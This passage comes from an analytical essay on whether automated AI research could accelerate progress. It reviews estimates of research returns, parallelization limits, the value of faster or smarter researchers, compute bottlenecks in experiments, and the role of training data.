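Forethought adjusts for this problem. Its essay starts from the estimates for separate fields and raises them, perhaps by up to a factor of two, because some improvements multiply one another, such as better training and faster running. It adds perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4 for r today. Holding hardware fixed then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, partly because some past algorithms could be discovered only at a larger scale of computing.

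These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are as large as the differences they are meant to settle. The final range, 0.5 to 2, is evenly balanced around the threshold, running from half of one to twice one. Eth and Davidson conclude that an acceleration on fixed hardware is "at least decently likely", which is compatible with that range. Their more confident finding is that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, but it concerns a period when hardware was growing too, and they measure effort by the number of human researchers.

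### Thorstad's objection and the reply

Thorstad uses the record of diminishing returns as one of five reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first catches are easy, and the fish that remain are warier and live deeper. One of his examples is drug research, where the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars spent fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

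He thinks AI researchers would also find research getting harder, because the difficulty lies in the problems and not in who works on them. He grants that AI systems would have one advantage, since they are good at storing large amounts of knowledge, while human researchers need longer and longer to learn what their predecessors found. But AI systems would still be left with the harder discoveries, because the easy ones would already have been made.

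One reply to the objection that research gets harder is that research effort would grow along with the technology. In an example from Forethought, each doubling of efficiency takes 50 per cent more papers than the last, but twice as many AI systems are writing them, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If each doubling took three times as many papers as the last, it would take one and a half times as long.

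So diminishing returns are compatible with both outcomes, and Thorstad needs evidence about their size. Moore's law, which he cites as a prime example, gives him little support. Chip density rose about three-million-fold, while the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. If the supply of chip researchers had grown in proportion to chip density, it would have grown far more than the difficulty did. Drugs and crops support him much better, because in those fields even a workforce that grew in proportion to the technology would not have kept up with the growing difficulty.

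Thorstad himself notes that diminishing research productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research effort yields, not how much effort AI systems can supply. This distinction explains an apparent conflict between sources. Cunningham and colleagues read the software estimates, including those in Forethought's essay, as evidence against acceleration "without additional feedback loops". An r above one leads to acceleration only if better AI adds to the research effort, creating such a loop.

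Thorstad's stronger point is that an r above one today may not last. An explosion in his sense requires growth over many orders of magnitude. The image recognition estimate covers about ten years, in which efficiency doubled roughly 13 times, or 10,000-fold. Another 20 or 30 doublings would go far beyond any observed range. Forethought also expects physical limits to end any acceleration, but argues that they probably don't lie just above human level, since humans were merely the first species on Earth able to do science. That is a good reason to expect room for improvement, but r could fall below one long before research reaches those limits.

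Thorstad also doubts that growth in computing capacity brings comparable growth in intelligence. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The importance of this result depends heavily on how performance is measured, because a fixed gain in chess rating could represent a small or a large change in usefulness. The objection doesn't affect the simplest version of the loop, in which better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of an unchanged system. It matters more for claims that each generation would be much better at research than the one before.

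### From human research to automated research

Research may have become harder partly for reasons that apply only to humans. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence from the economist Benjamin Jones that inventors have been getting their first patents at later ages and working in larger teams, because they have more to learn before they can contribute. Part of the measured decline in research productivity therefore comes from the longer training that people need. A developer can copy a trained AI system and does not have to train each copy separately, so r could be higher for automated research than for human research.

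Other differences would make it lower. The historical estimates come from fields where effort grew gradually, by a few per cent a year in the economy and faster in AI, whereas automation could multiply a field's cognitive labour within months. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews of earlier estimates. One found that past discoveries reduce later progress only weakly. The other found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, which corresponds to a low λ. If λ is low, a sudden increase in researchers would produce much less progress than the same increase spread over decades.

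The estimate for image recognition measures how efficiently a system can be trained, whereas the number of AI systems available to do research depends on how efficiently they run. The two have often improved together, but they don't have to. Counting researchers also treats all their work as one input, although it includes choosing problems, noticing suspicious results and deciding which improvements are worth having. AI systems might be better than people at some of these tasks and worse at others, in which case doubling their number wouldn't be equivalent to the doublings of human researchers behind the historical estimates.

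Better data could narrow some of these gaps. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems for research, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Comparing companies that divide their spending differently would help separate the effect of researchers from that of computing power, which is not yet possible with public data.

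## What do more, faster or smarter researchers add?

Estimates of r treat all extra researchers as equivalent, but automation would change more than the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect a "larger, smarter, and faster" research workforce. Fifty copies of a researcher may add much less than one researcher who thinks 50 times as fast, or one with better ideas.

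### Duplicated work

Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas and 100 teams, and each team picks an idea at random without knowing what the others have chosen. On average they test about 63 different ideas, because many teams pick the same ones. With 200 teams the number rises to about 87, so doubling the workforce increases useful output by only 37 per cent.

Coordination can remove the duplication. If the first 100 teams divided the 100 ideas among themselves, they would test all of them. The next 100 teams would then have nothing to do until the first results led to new ideas.

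In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) argues that a group of agents can outperform each of its members and still need more total computation than a single system with their combined resources, partly because the group has to set up and maintain its own organisation. He cites OpenAI's report that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each. So thousands of agents can work on one mathematical problem at once, but the figures include no comparable run with 100 or 1,000 agents, so they don't show how much the extra agents added.

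People are also limited because they can share ideas only by talking and writing. Yudkowsky gives the example of a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played against a team over the internet. More than 50,000 people joined the team at some point, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky points out that the strong players couldn't copy their skill to the others, as AI systems might be able to. However, many of the voters were not strong players, and Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, both of which weaken the example.

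Yudkowsky also thinks that science as a whole makes poor use of extra people. By his rough judgement, the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. One possible reason is that discoveries have to build on one another, which would limit AI researchers too. He finds human causes, such as bureaucracy, more plausible. Neither explanation is needed if research gets harder as a field advances, as Bloom and colleagues found. A growing workforce could then produce merely steady progress even if nobody duplicated anyone's work.

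### A ceiling on parallel research

The exponent λ in the growth model allows for crowding, but extra effort always helps. With λ at 0.6, a millionfold increase in research effort makes progress about 4,000 times as fast, and a further increase makes it faster still. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

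Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, uses the term "parallelization technology" for the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining research. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, because it would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is another. This technology limits how much research effort a field can use at any moment, and raising that limit is itself a research problem. He thinks that in the past the limit usually rose fast enough that a shortage of researchers held fields back more than the limit did. Automation could reverse that by adding researchers much faster than before.

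The outcome then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases, all assuming that r is high enough for an explosion in the conventional model. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research inputs, the explosion happens in full. If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

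For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 in the growth equation, r is 1.2, and keeping growth steady takes about 1.78 times as much usable effort after each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, A. The table assumes that the ceiling is the limiting factor from the start and that the first doubling takes four months.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of A | 1st doubling | 10th doubling | 20th doubling |
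|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (as fast as the number of AI researchers) | 4 months | 2.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 1.9-fold | 4 months | 2.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 1.78-fold | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.5-fold | 4 months | 10 months | 28 months |

The first three rows correspond to the three cases. In the last one, the ceiling rises too slowly to sustain even steady growth, so progress slows down. Since r is 1.2 in every row, knowing r exactly would not be enough to tell the rows apart. An r below one would still rule out acceleration on fixed hardware.

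*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a milder version of the idea, in which laboratories give extra researchers the most easily divided tasks first. λ then falls as the number of researchers grows, but there is no hard ceiling.

### Copies that coordinate well and think alike

However many chips a laboratory has, it can't try every possible model, so its researchers have to choose what to try, avoid overlapping plans and learn from one another's results. Trammell calculates that if a model had 10 trillion parameters and each could take only two values, a device that stored all the possible versions would be so large that light could not have crossed it in the time since the Big Bang. Many experiments also consist of computations that have to be done in sequence. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten the sequence.

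AI systems may coordinate much better than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly, and they presumably won't leave to found rival companies. Trammell thinks switching from human to machine researchers could therefore bring a large one-off rise in the ceiling. But if the number of AI researchers keeps growing fast enough, they will eventually reach the new ceiling too.

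The similarity that helps copies coordinate also gives them the same biases, so a hundred of them may all overlook the same idea. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about what the theory meant. In the earlier example, the 100 teams would crowd onto the same few ideas instead of choosing at random. Trammell calls this a severe limitation today but expects developers to overcome it eventually, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

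### Why speed is different from numbers

Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so researchers can't make them in parallel. As Yudkowsky points out, nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. If a project has 50 steps that each take a day and depend on the one before, 50 researchers need 50 days, the same as one researcher, while one who thinks 50 times as fast needs a single day. If the steps are independent, the fast researcher can do them in turn and still finish in a day, as 50 researchers would. For work that consists only of thinking, faster researchers are therefore at least as useful as proportionally more researchers. In the growth model, having 50 times as many researchers speeds up progress only about tenfold if λ is 0.6, and about fivefold if it is 0.4.

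In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to guess what faster researchers would add. They imagine three AI companies with the same total amount of computing, measured in years of work by an H100, an Nvidia chip. The companies differ in how long their researchers have to use it, how many researchers they have, and how good those researchers are.

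| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | today's median at a leading AI company | similar to today's leading companies after rapid hiring | equal to the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

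AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's achievements. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they argue that it should also bring at least a tenfold gain. Their best guess is a 20-fold gain, or 20 years of progress in algorithms in one year.

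That guess already allows for a lot of wasted labour. To account for crowding, Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the fiftyfold rise in staff at AutomatedCorp adds no more than the fivefold rise from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, which is roughly a threefold gain. This amounts to assuming that λ falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Combined with a fiftyfold increase in speed, that threefold gain would give about 150 times as much effective labour, before any gain in quality. They also assume that developers have solved the problem of copies thinking alike.

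The argument depends on the two steps being symmetrical, but for many inputs they aren't. A wheat field with a hundredth of its usual water produces far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water adds little. Greenblatt and Lifland raise this example themselves but doubt that it applies, because the computing power used in AI research has risen more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without ceasing to be useful. However, the number of researchers also grew over that period, so the record doesn't show that far more thinking would help if computing power stayed the same.

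Their other reply is to imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people. To these aliens, human laboratories would seem sped up, and the aliens could raise the same doubts about whether the extra speed would help. We have no particular reason to think that returns start to diminish at exactly human speed. This is a good reason not to assume a sharp break at today's level, but it doesn't rule one out.

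Readers' comments also suggest that the intuition about SlowCorp comes partly from other things. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) points out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and no methods suited to that ratio. If AI research had developed under such conditions, it would rely far more on automated searches, and SlowCorp would do better. Another commenter's intuition came mainly from the fact that ten times as many chips don't make a training run ten times as fast, a difficulty Greenblatt and Lifland ask people to ignore.

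The thought experiment is more useful as a test of consistency than as an estimate. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be crippled, but that AutomatedCorp would hardly outpace NormalCorp, needs to explain why returns drop off around the present level. The thought experiment can't isolate the return to speed, because the companies' researchers also differ in number and quality.

One such explanation is that fast researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, calculates that if 40 per cent of the work becomes 90 times as fast, the work as a whole gets only about 65 per cent faster. Yudkowsky argues that most fields are not limited by their instruments. Most laboratories close while their researchers sleep, which he takes to mean that thinking is scarcer than equipment. Astronomy is an exception, because astronomers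 schedule every minute on their telescopes. By the same test, AI research looks more like astronomy, since large training runs continue day and night.

### Research taste

Yudkowsky expects better thinking to matter more than faster thinking, noting that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons.

In AI research, much of the debate about quality concerns "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running. In an interview that appears in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas said that researchers have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is choosing among them with very imperfect information. A change that helps a small model can make a large one worse, and a trend from small test runs may not continue in larger ones.

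Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month, and five of them lead to useful improvements. If better taste doubles the success rate, the laboratory gets ten improvements, as many as if it had run twice as many experiments instead. Taste is therefore especially valuable when computing power is scarce. But the success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the gain in this example is at most twentyfold unless better taste also leads to more important discoveries.

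AI systems might raise the success rate without having exceptional taste. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested that plentiful AI labour could eliminate subtle bugs, stop unpromising experiments early and make every experiment as informative as today's best. Some expected only a small effect. Their guesses for the overall pace of AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times today's, and they emphasised their uncertainty.

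Forecasters have begun to treat research taste separately from the number of researchers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose blog carried the slow corporations essay, has a model with a separate term for taste. Trammell borrows the term for AI systems that each become more intelligent over time, which he counts as a way to speed up progress without adding researchers. The slow corporations essay measures quality more simply, by comparison with today's researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland note that the best researchers matter more than the median one. Losing its few best researchers might therefore hurt a company more than making all its other staff equally good would help it.

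More capable AI systems may not be enough to sustain exponential growth unless their number also grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two kinds of improvement separately. If AI systems only become cheaper to run, their number grows until the tasks that only people can do slow down the rest. If they only become more capable, their number stays fixed, and a fixed population can't sustain exponential growth while research keeps getting harder. This second result assumes that greater capability raises the limit on what research can achieve but adds no research labour. It might not hold if better research taste kept making each experiment more valuable.

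### Do small differences between minds have large effects?

Yudkowsky bases his case for high returns to quality on differences between people and between species. The mathematician John von Neumann, reputedly the cleverest person of his time, produced far more than twice the scientific output of an average person, apparently without needing a brain even twice the average size.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought early humans little benefit, brains should have shrunk whenever a mutation made them more efficient, because a smaller brain could have done the same job on less food. They grew instead, which suggests that better mental "algorithms" made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each step towards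 modern humans took evolution ten times as long as the one before. Since natural selection has no foresight, he expects researchers who can deliberately redesign a mind to do much better.

This evidence counts against the claim that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, but it is of little use for judging the returns to research. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring, and a slightly better mind could have been decisive in competition with other humans without being much better at science. Yudkowsky acknowledges that very little can be inferred from the record about how large the returns are.

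The gap between humans and chimpanzees may also come largely from a one-off change. Language let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations, and greater intelligence can't repeat that gain. Yudkowsky replies that other thresholds probably lie ahead, such as the ability to copy complete skills from one mind to another. He admits that records of past growth can hardly settle the question.

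The opposing view, which Yudkowsky describes as the "intelligence fizzle", is that extra intelligence helps little with complex problems. In many problems, the number of possibilities multiplies with each step. If every move in a game allows ten replies, ten times as much computing lets a player look only one move further ahead, and a thousand times as much only three. If research is like this, millions of von Neumanns would achieve only a little more than one. Earlier scientists would also have already made the easy discoveries.

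Chess only partly supports this argument. Kasparov competed with IBM's Deep Blue computer while examining only a tiny fraction of the positions it searched, because he recognised which moves deserved attention. Good judgement can evidently replace a great deal of search. But chess players develop their judgement over thousands of games with clear results, while researchers get far less practice at choosing between large experiments.

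Thorstad doubts that much evidence supports the case for large returns. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design AI systems. He also finds that many of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples of rapid improvement plausibly describe what might happen but offer no evidence that it will.

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) makes the dispute more concrete with a model that quantifies the "marginal returns to intelligence". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the phrase to ask which other factors limit progress when intelligence is abundant. Jones wants to link AI benchmarks to opportunities for faster progress in particular fields. That seems more promising than looking for one answer for all fields, because extra intelligence could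 help a great deal in mathematics and much less in a field that needs a new telescope to advance.

### How to measure the returns

Researchers have measured only one of the three returns, the return to numbers, and only for people. The estimates of λ come from fields whose workforces grew gradually, so they don't show where a ceiling might lie. No comparable record exists for speed, because nobody can make a human researcher think 50 times as fast. The evidence on quality comes mostly from exceptional individuals, evolutionary history and experts' guesses. Tests comparing the research judgement of AI systems and people don't directly show how much progress better judgement would bring.

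Trammell writes that the limits on parallel research have "barely been studied", and proposes an experiment. Researchers would give AI agents in groups of increasing size, for example 10, 100 and 1,000, the same well-defined problem and a fixed period, such as one day, then measure each group's progress. The problem might be making NanoGPT, a compact open-source language model, train more efficiently. At some size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or make coordination harder. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far investment can raise that size.

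The fixed period helps to separate crowding from the growing difficulty of research, since every group starts with the same program and has the same time to improve it. The separation would be imperfect, because a large group that quickly found the easy improvements would spend the rest of the day on harder ones. Trammell also suggests studying the past improvements to NanoGPT. If those improvements work independently, many agents could have found them at the same time, but if each depends on earlier ones, extra agents would have had to wait. Either approach would provide evidence about a small program with quick, clear results, where parallel work is probably easier than in developing a leading model.

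## Would a shortage of computing power or data stop the loop in AI research?

To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two, often at several sizes. These experiments use the same expensive chips as the training of finished models, so if a laboratory suddenly gained a million AI researchers, most of them might have to wait for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI progress could accelerate on a fixed amount of hardware. Some models of automated research leave out this constraint. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, covers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking.

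### Where research computing goes

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of models it released or announced. The rest went on basic research, trial runs at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and models that were never released.

Both figures are rough. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last quarter. The documents spread research computing over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. The cost of the final runs is uncertain because, for GPT-4.5 alone, Epoch AI estimates that the final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even if the final runs cost three times the central estimate, they would account for less than a third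 of the total.

Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent only a minority of their R&D compute budgets on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the documents both companies published when they went public. Final runs took about 23 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. The split of actual computation could differ from the split of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

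Spending has risen steeply since then. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2025, and reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026. Neither figure shows how much goes to experiments. AI systems that do research also need chips, and they now compete with experiments for them. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share it is hard to know how much computing that represents.

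### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Researchers who are short of chips can plan more carefully and run fewer trials. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another in this way. Economists often assume that it stays the same whatever the mix of inputs, which gives the constant-elasticity production function:

R = (w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

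R is research effort, E is experimental compute and L is cognitive labour, each measured relative to its present level. The weight w is the importance of experiments today. If w is 0.5, raising either input by 1 per cent raises research effort by about 0.5 per cent.

With equal weights and σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes R = 1/(0.5/E + 0.5/L). If experimental compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero and R approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so unlimited labour would only double research effort. With σ at 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−4), or 16. If σ is one or more, there is no ceiling. At exactly one, the formula reduces to R = E^w × L^(1−w). The table shows research effort relative to today's, with the number of chips for experiments held fixed.

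| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | no ceiling |

The effect on progress is smaller still if researchers get in one another's way. With λ at 0.6, a sixteenfold rise in research effort makes progress about five times as fast, and a doubling makes it about 1.5 times as fast.

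These ceilings depend heavily on the weights. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), puts the weight of computing power at about two thirds, which would lower the two ceilings to 1.5 and about five. The weights in turn depend on the starting point. With σ at 0.5, a laboratory with today's chips but only a hundredth of today's researchers could raise its output about 100-fold by adding labour. A ceiling of two therefore applies only if labour and experiments now limit research about equally, which nobody has established.

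Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the condition for lasting acceleration depends on σ when the chips for experiments are fixed. If σ is above one, r has to exceed one, as usual. If σ is exactly one, r has to exceed one divided by labour's share. With a share of one third, r would have to be above three, which is why Ho and Whitfill find that computing power cuts the effective return about threefold, to below one.

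If σ is below one, research effort eventually levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress might accelerate for a time before then, but it could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough for an explosion.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

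Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Here σ is the percentage rise in computing power per employee for each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so companies should have bought far more of it per employee if the two can easily replace each other, and only slightly more if they can't.

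The 27 yearly observations gave a σ of 2.58, which means labour and computing power can easily replace each other. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not prevent an acceleration.

The second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As leading models grow, researchers may need larger trials to learn anything useful about them, so Whitfill and Wu divided research computing by the computing power used to train each company's models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more near-frontier experiments.

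There are reasons to distrust both results. If the first version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The first estimate also depends on how one prices computing power. An alternative method in the appendix gives 0.89, which Whitfill and Wu describe as qualitatively similar, although it is below one and the first estimate is above one. With equal weights, 0.89 would imply a ceiling of about 300-fold, which would still allow an enormous speed-up.

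A more basic problem with the second version is that the companies do not publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's figures suggest that computing for everything except final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs that year. Fixing the ratio also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how staff numbers changed. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, σ would not be affected, but Whitfill and Wu warn that a ratio that changed over time could make the second estimate badly wrong.

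They draw no firm conclusion because the data cover so few companies, the wages are partly guessed, and the staff counts mix researchers with everyone else. Even perfect records would cover only the changes that companies made, and no company has increased its labour a hundredfold while keeping the same number of chips. A direct test would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives, such as varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

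### Gains that appear only at large scale

Growing computing power may also have contributed to past progress in a way that estimates of r miss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance.

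Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, an older type of model, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding estimates from other research for better data and other untested improvements brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

Comparing models of different sizes narrowed the gap. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a 2017 design that replaced LSTMs. At an easy performance target, the LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as a modern transformer. At a harder target it needed 29 times as much, and the trend implied about 77 times as much at the level of computing common in 2017. At 2023 levels, the extrapolated gain from switching to early transformers was 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training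 text, which also matters more for large models, gave a 3.7-fold gain. With the remaining improvements, the total gain was 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, 88 per cent of it came from the two changes whose value depends on scale.

Algorithmic efficiency can therefore appear to rise when nobody has discovered anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers, all built in the same way. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage increases with size, but it doesn't grow at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Part of the measured progress in A may have come from buying more chips, and that part would end if the amount of hardware stopped growing.

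At least some of the 88 per cent of gains would have been possible on fixed hardware. A laboratory that had 2023's chips but still used LSTMs would have gained several hundredfold by switching to transformers. But it would have had to discover the transformer first, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that the most valuable inventions may look modest or even harmful in small tests. They conclude that limits on computing power could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

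Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how limited computing power could stop the loop. In it, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. With training compute at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers could then invent better algorithms that no existing computer was large enough to exploit. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation for why past algorithms have favoured large scale, which is that developers may have found such algorithms because they expected larger computers. Researchers who expected their hardware to stay the same might look for different ones.

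The results come from models with fewer than 30 million parameters and are extrapolated to the far larger models of 2023. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might shrink the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25 per cent, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the explained gain. But they did not cover reasoning models or other advances since 2023.

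Computing power could limit the loop even if the supply of hardware kept growing. Epoch AI argues that the overall build-out of AI computing would have to accelerate for frontier models to keep scaling, and capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### Getting more from the same chips

Eth and Davidson anticipated much of this in the Forethought essay that collects estimates of r. They first reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power experiments need. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

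If this reply is right, it largely removes the problem. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many useful experiments, both inputs in the production function double. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds one.

But an experiment the size of GPT-3 may reveal little about improving a model thousands of times as capable. If useful experiments always need a fixed share of the computing power of a leading model's training run, better algorithms don't provide more of them. The developer can train a better model with the same chips, but the trials needed to improve that model take up as much of the hardware as before. The number of useful experiments may instead grow with efficiency, but more slowly. If each doubling of efficiency brought only 41 per cent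 more useful experiments and σ was below one, research effort would eventually grow only half as fast as efficiency, and r would have to exceed two.

The two estimates by Whitfill and Wu differ for much the same reason. The most important factor is how large an experiment has to be, relative to the leading models, to give a reliable result.

Eth and Davidson expect researchers to learn a lot from small experiments, because the performance of language models rises predictably with computing power. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. This is good evidence that developers can forecast how a known method will perform at larger scale. Using small experiments to choose between methods is harder. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published rules for dividing computing power between model size and training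 data, but later work found that these rules were wrong for large models, partly because the experiments behind them had been too small.

Extrapolation from small experiments also has to keep improving to sustain an acceleration. Whitfill and Wu show that learning from experiments a thousandth of the full size multiplies the number of experiments by a thousand but does not change the condition for an explosion. Eth and Davidson also suggest using plentiful AI labour to get more out of each experiment, but this would not change the condition either. If it made experiments three times as informative, the result would be a one-time threefold rise in the ceiling.

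Eth and Davidson also suggest moving to research that needs fewer large experiments, such as prompting, fine-tuning and the software around a model. There is probably a lot to gain here, but these methods may come to need more computing power. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, already uses a lot of it, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it learns to scale up this later stage of training. Another possibility Eth and Davidson raise is that automated researchers could abandon machine learning and design intelligent systems directly. That would avoid the bottleneck, but people tried to design intelligence by hand for decades with limited success, and there is no evidence yet that AI systems would do better.

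Eth and Davidson don't claim that these replies settle the question, and their estimate of r on fixed hardware is lower if progress requires large experiments.

### Is data a separate limit?

Even with enough chips, a model needs data to learn from. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 post, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". On this view, much of the improvement that people credit to better algorithms came from better training data. Developers learned to filter out poor web text and spent heavily on data for the later stages of training.

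For pre-training up to 2023, the claim that better data produced most of the efficiency gain looks too strong. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they cite a large comparison in which the best new dataset brought a claimed tenfold gain in efficiency, while most older web datasets differed by no more than threefold. Their reconstruction of the overall gain falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. If better data explained that whole gap, it would account for about a fifth of the gain, measured in doublings. Data could still have mattered more, because the reconstruction is an extrapolation and leaves out the later stages of training, where developers have invested heavily in new data.

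Developers can probably gain only once from filtering the web better. They can keep adding material for later stages of training, but it is expensive to make. To improve at medical advice, for example, a model may need realistic cases and experts who can judge its answers. To improve at programming, it needs training environments, which are software in which it can attempt tasks and receive a score. Developers buy some of this data from specialised companies such as Surge AI and Scale AI. If every new skill needed thousands of hours of expert work, people would remain a bottleneck even in a laboratory where AI systems did all the research.

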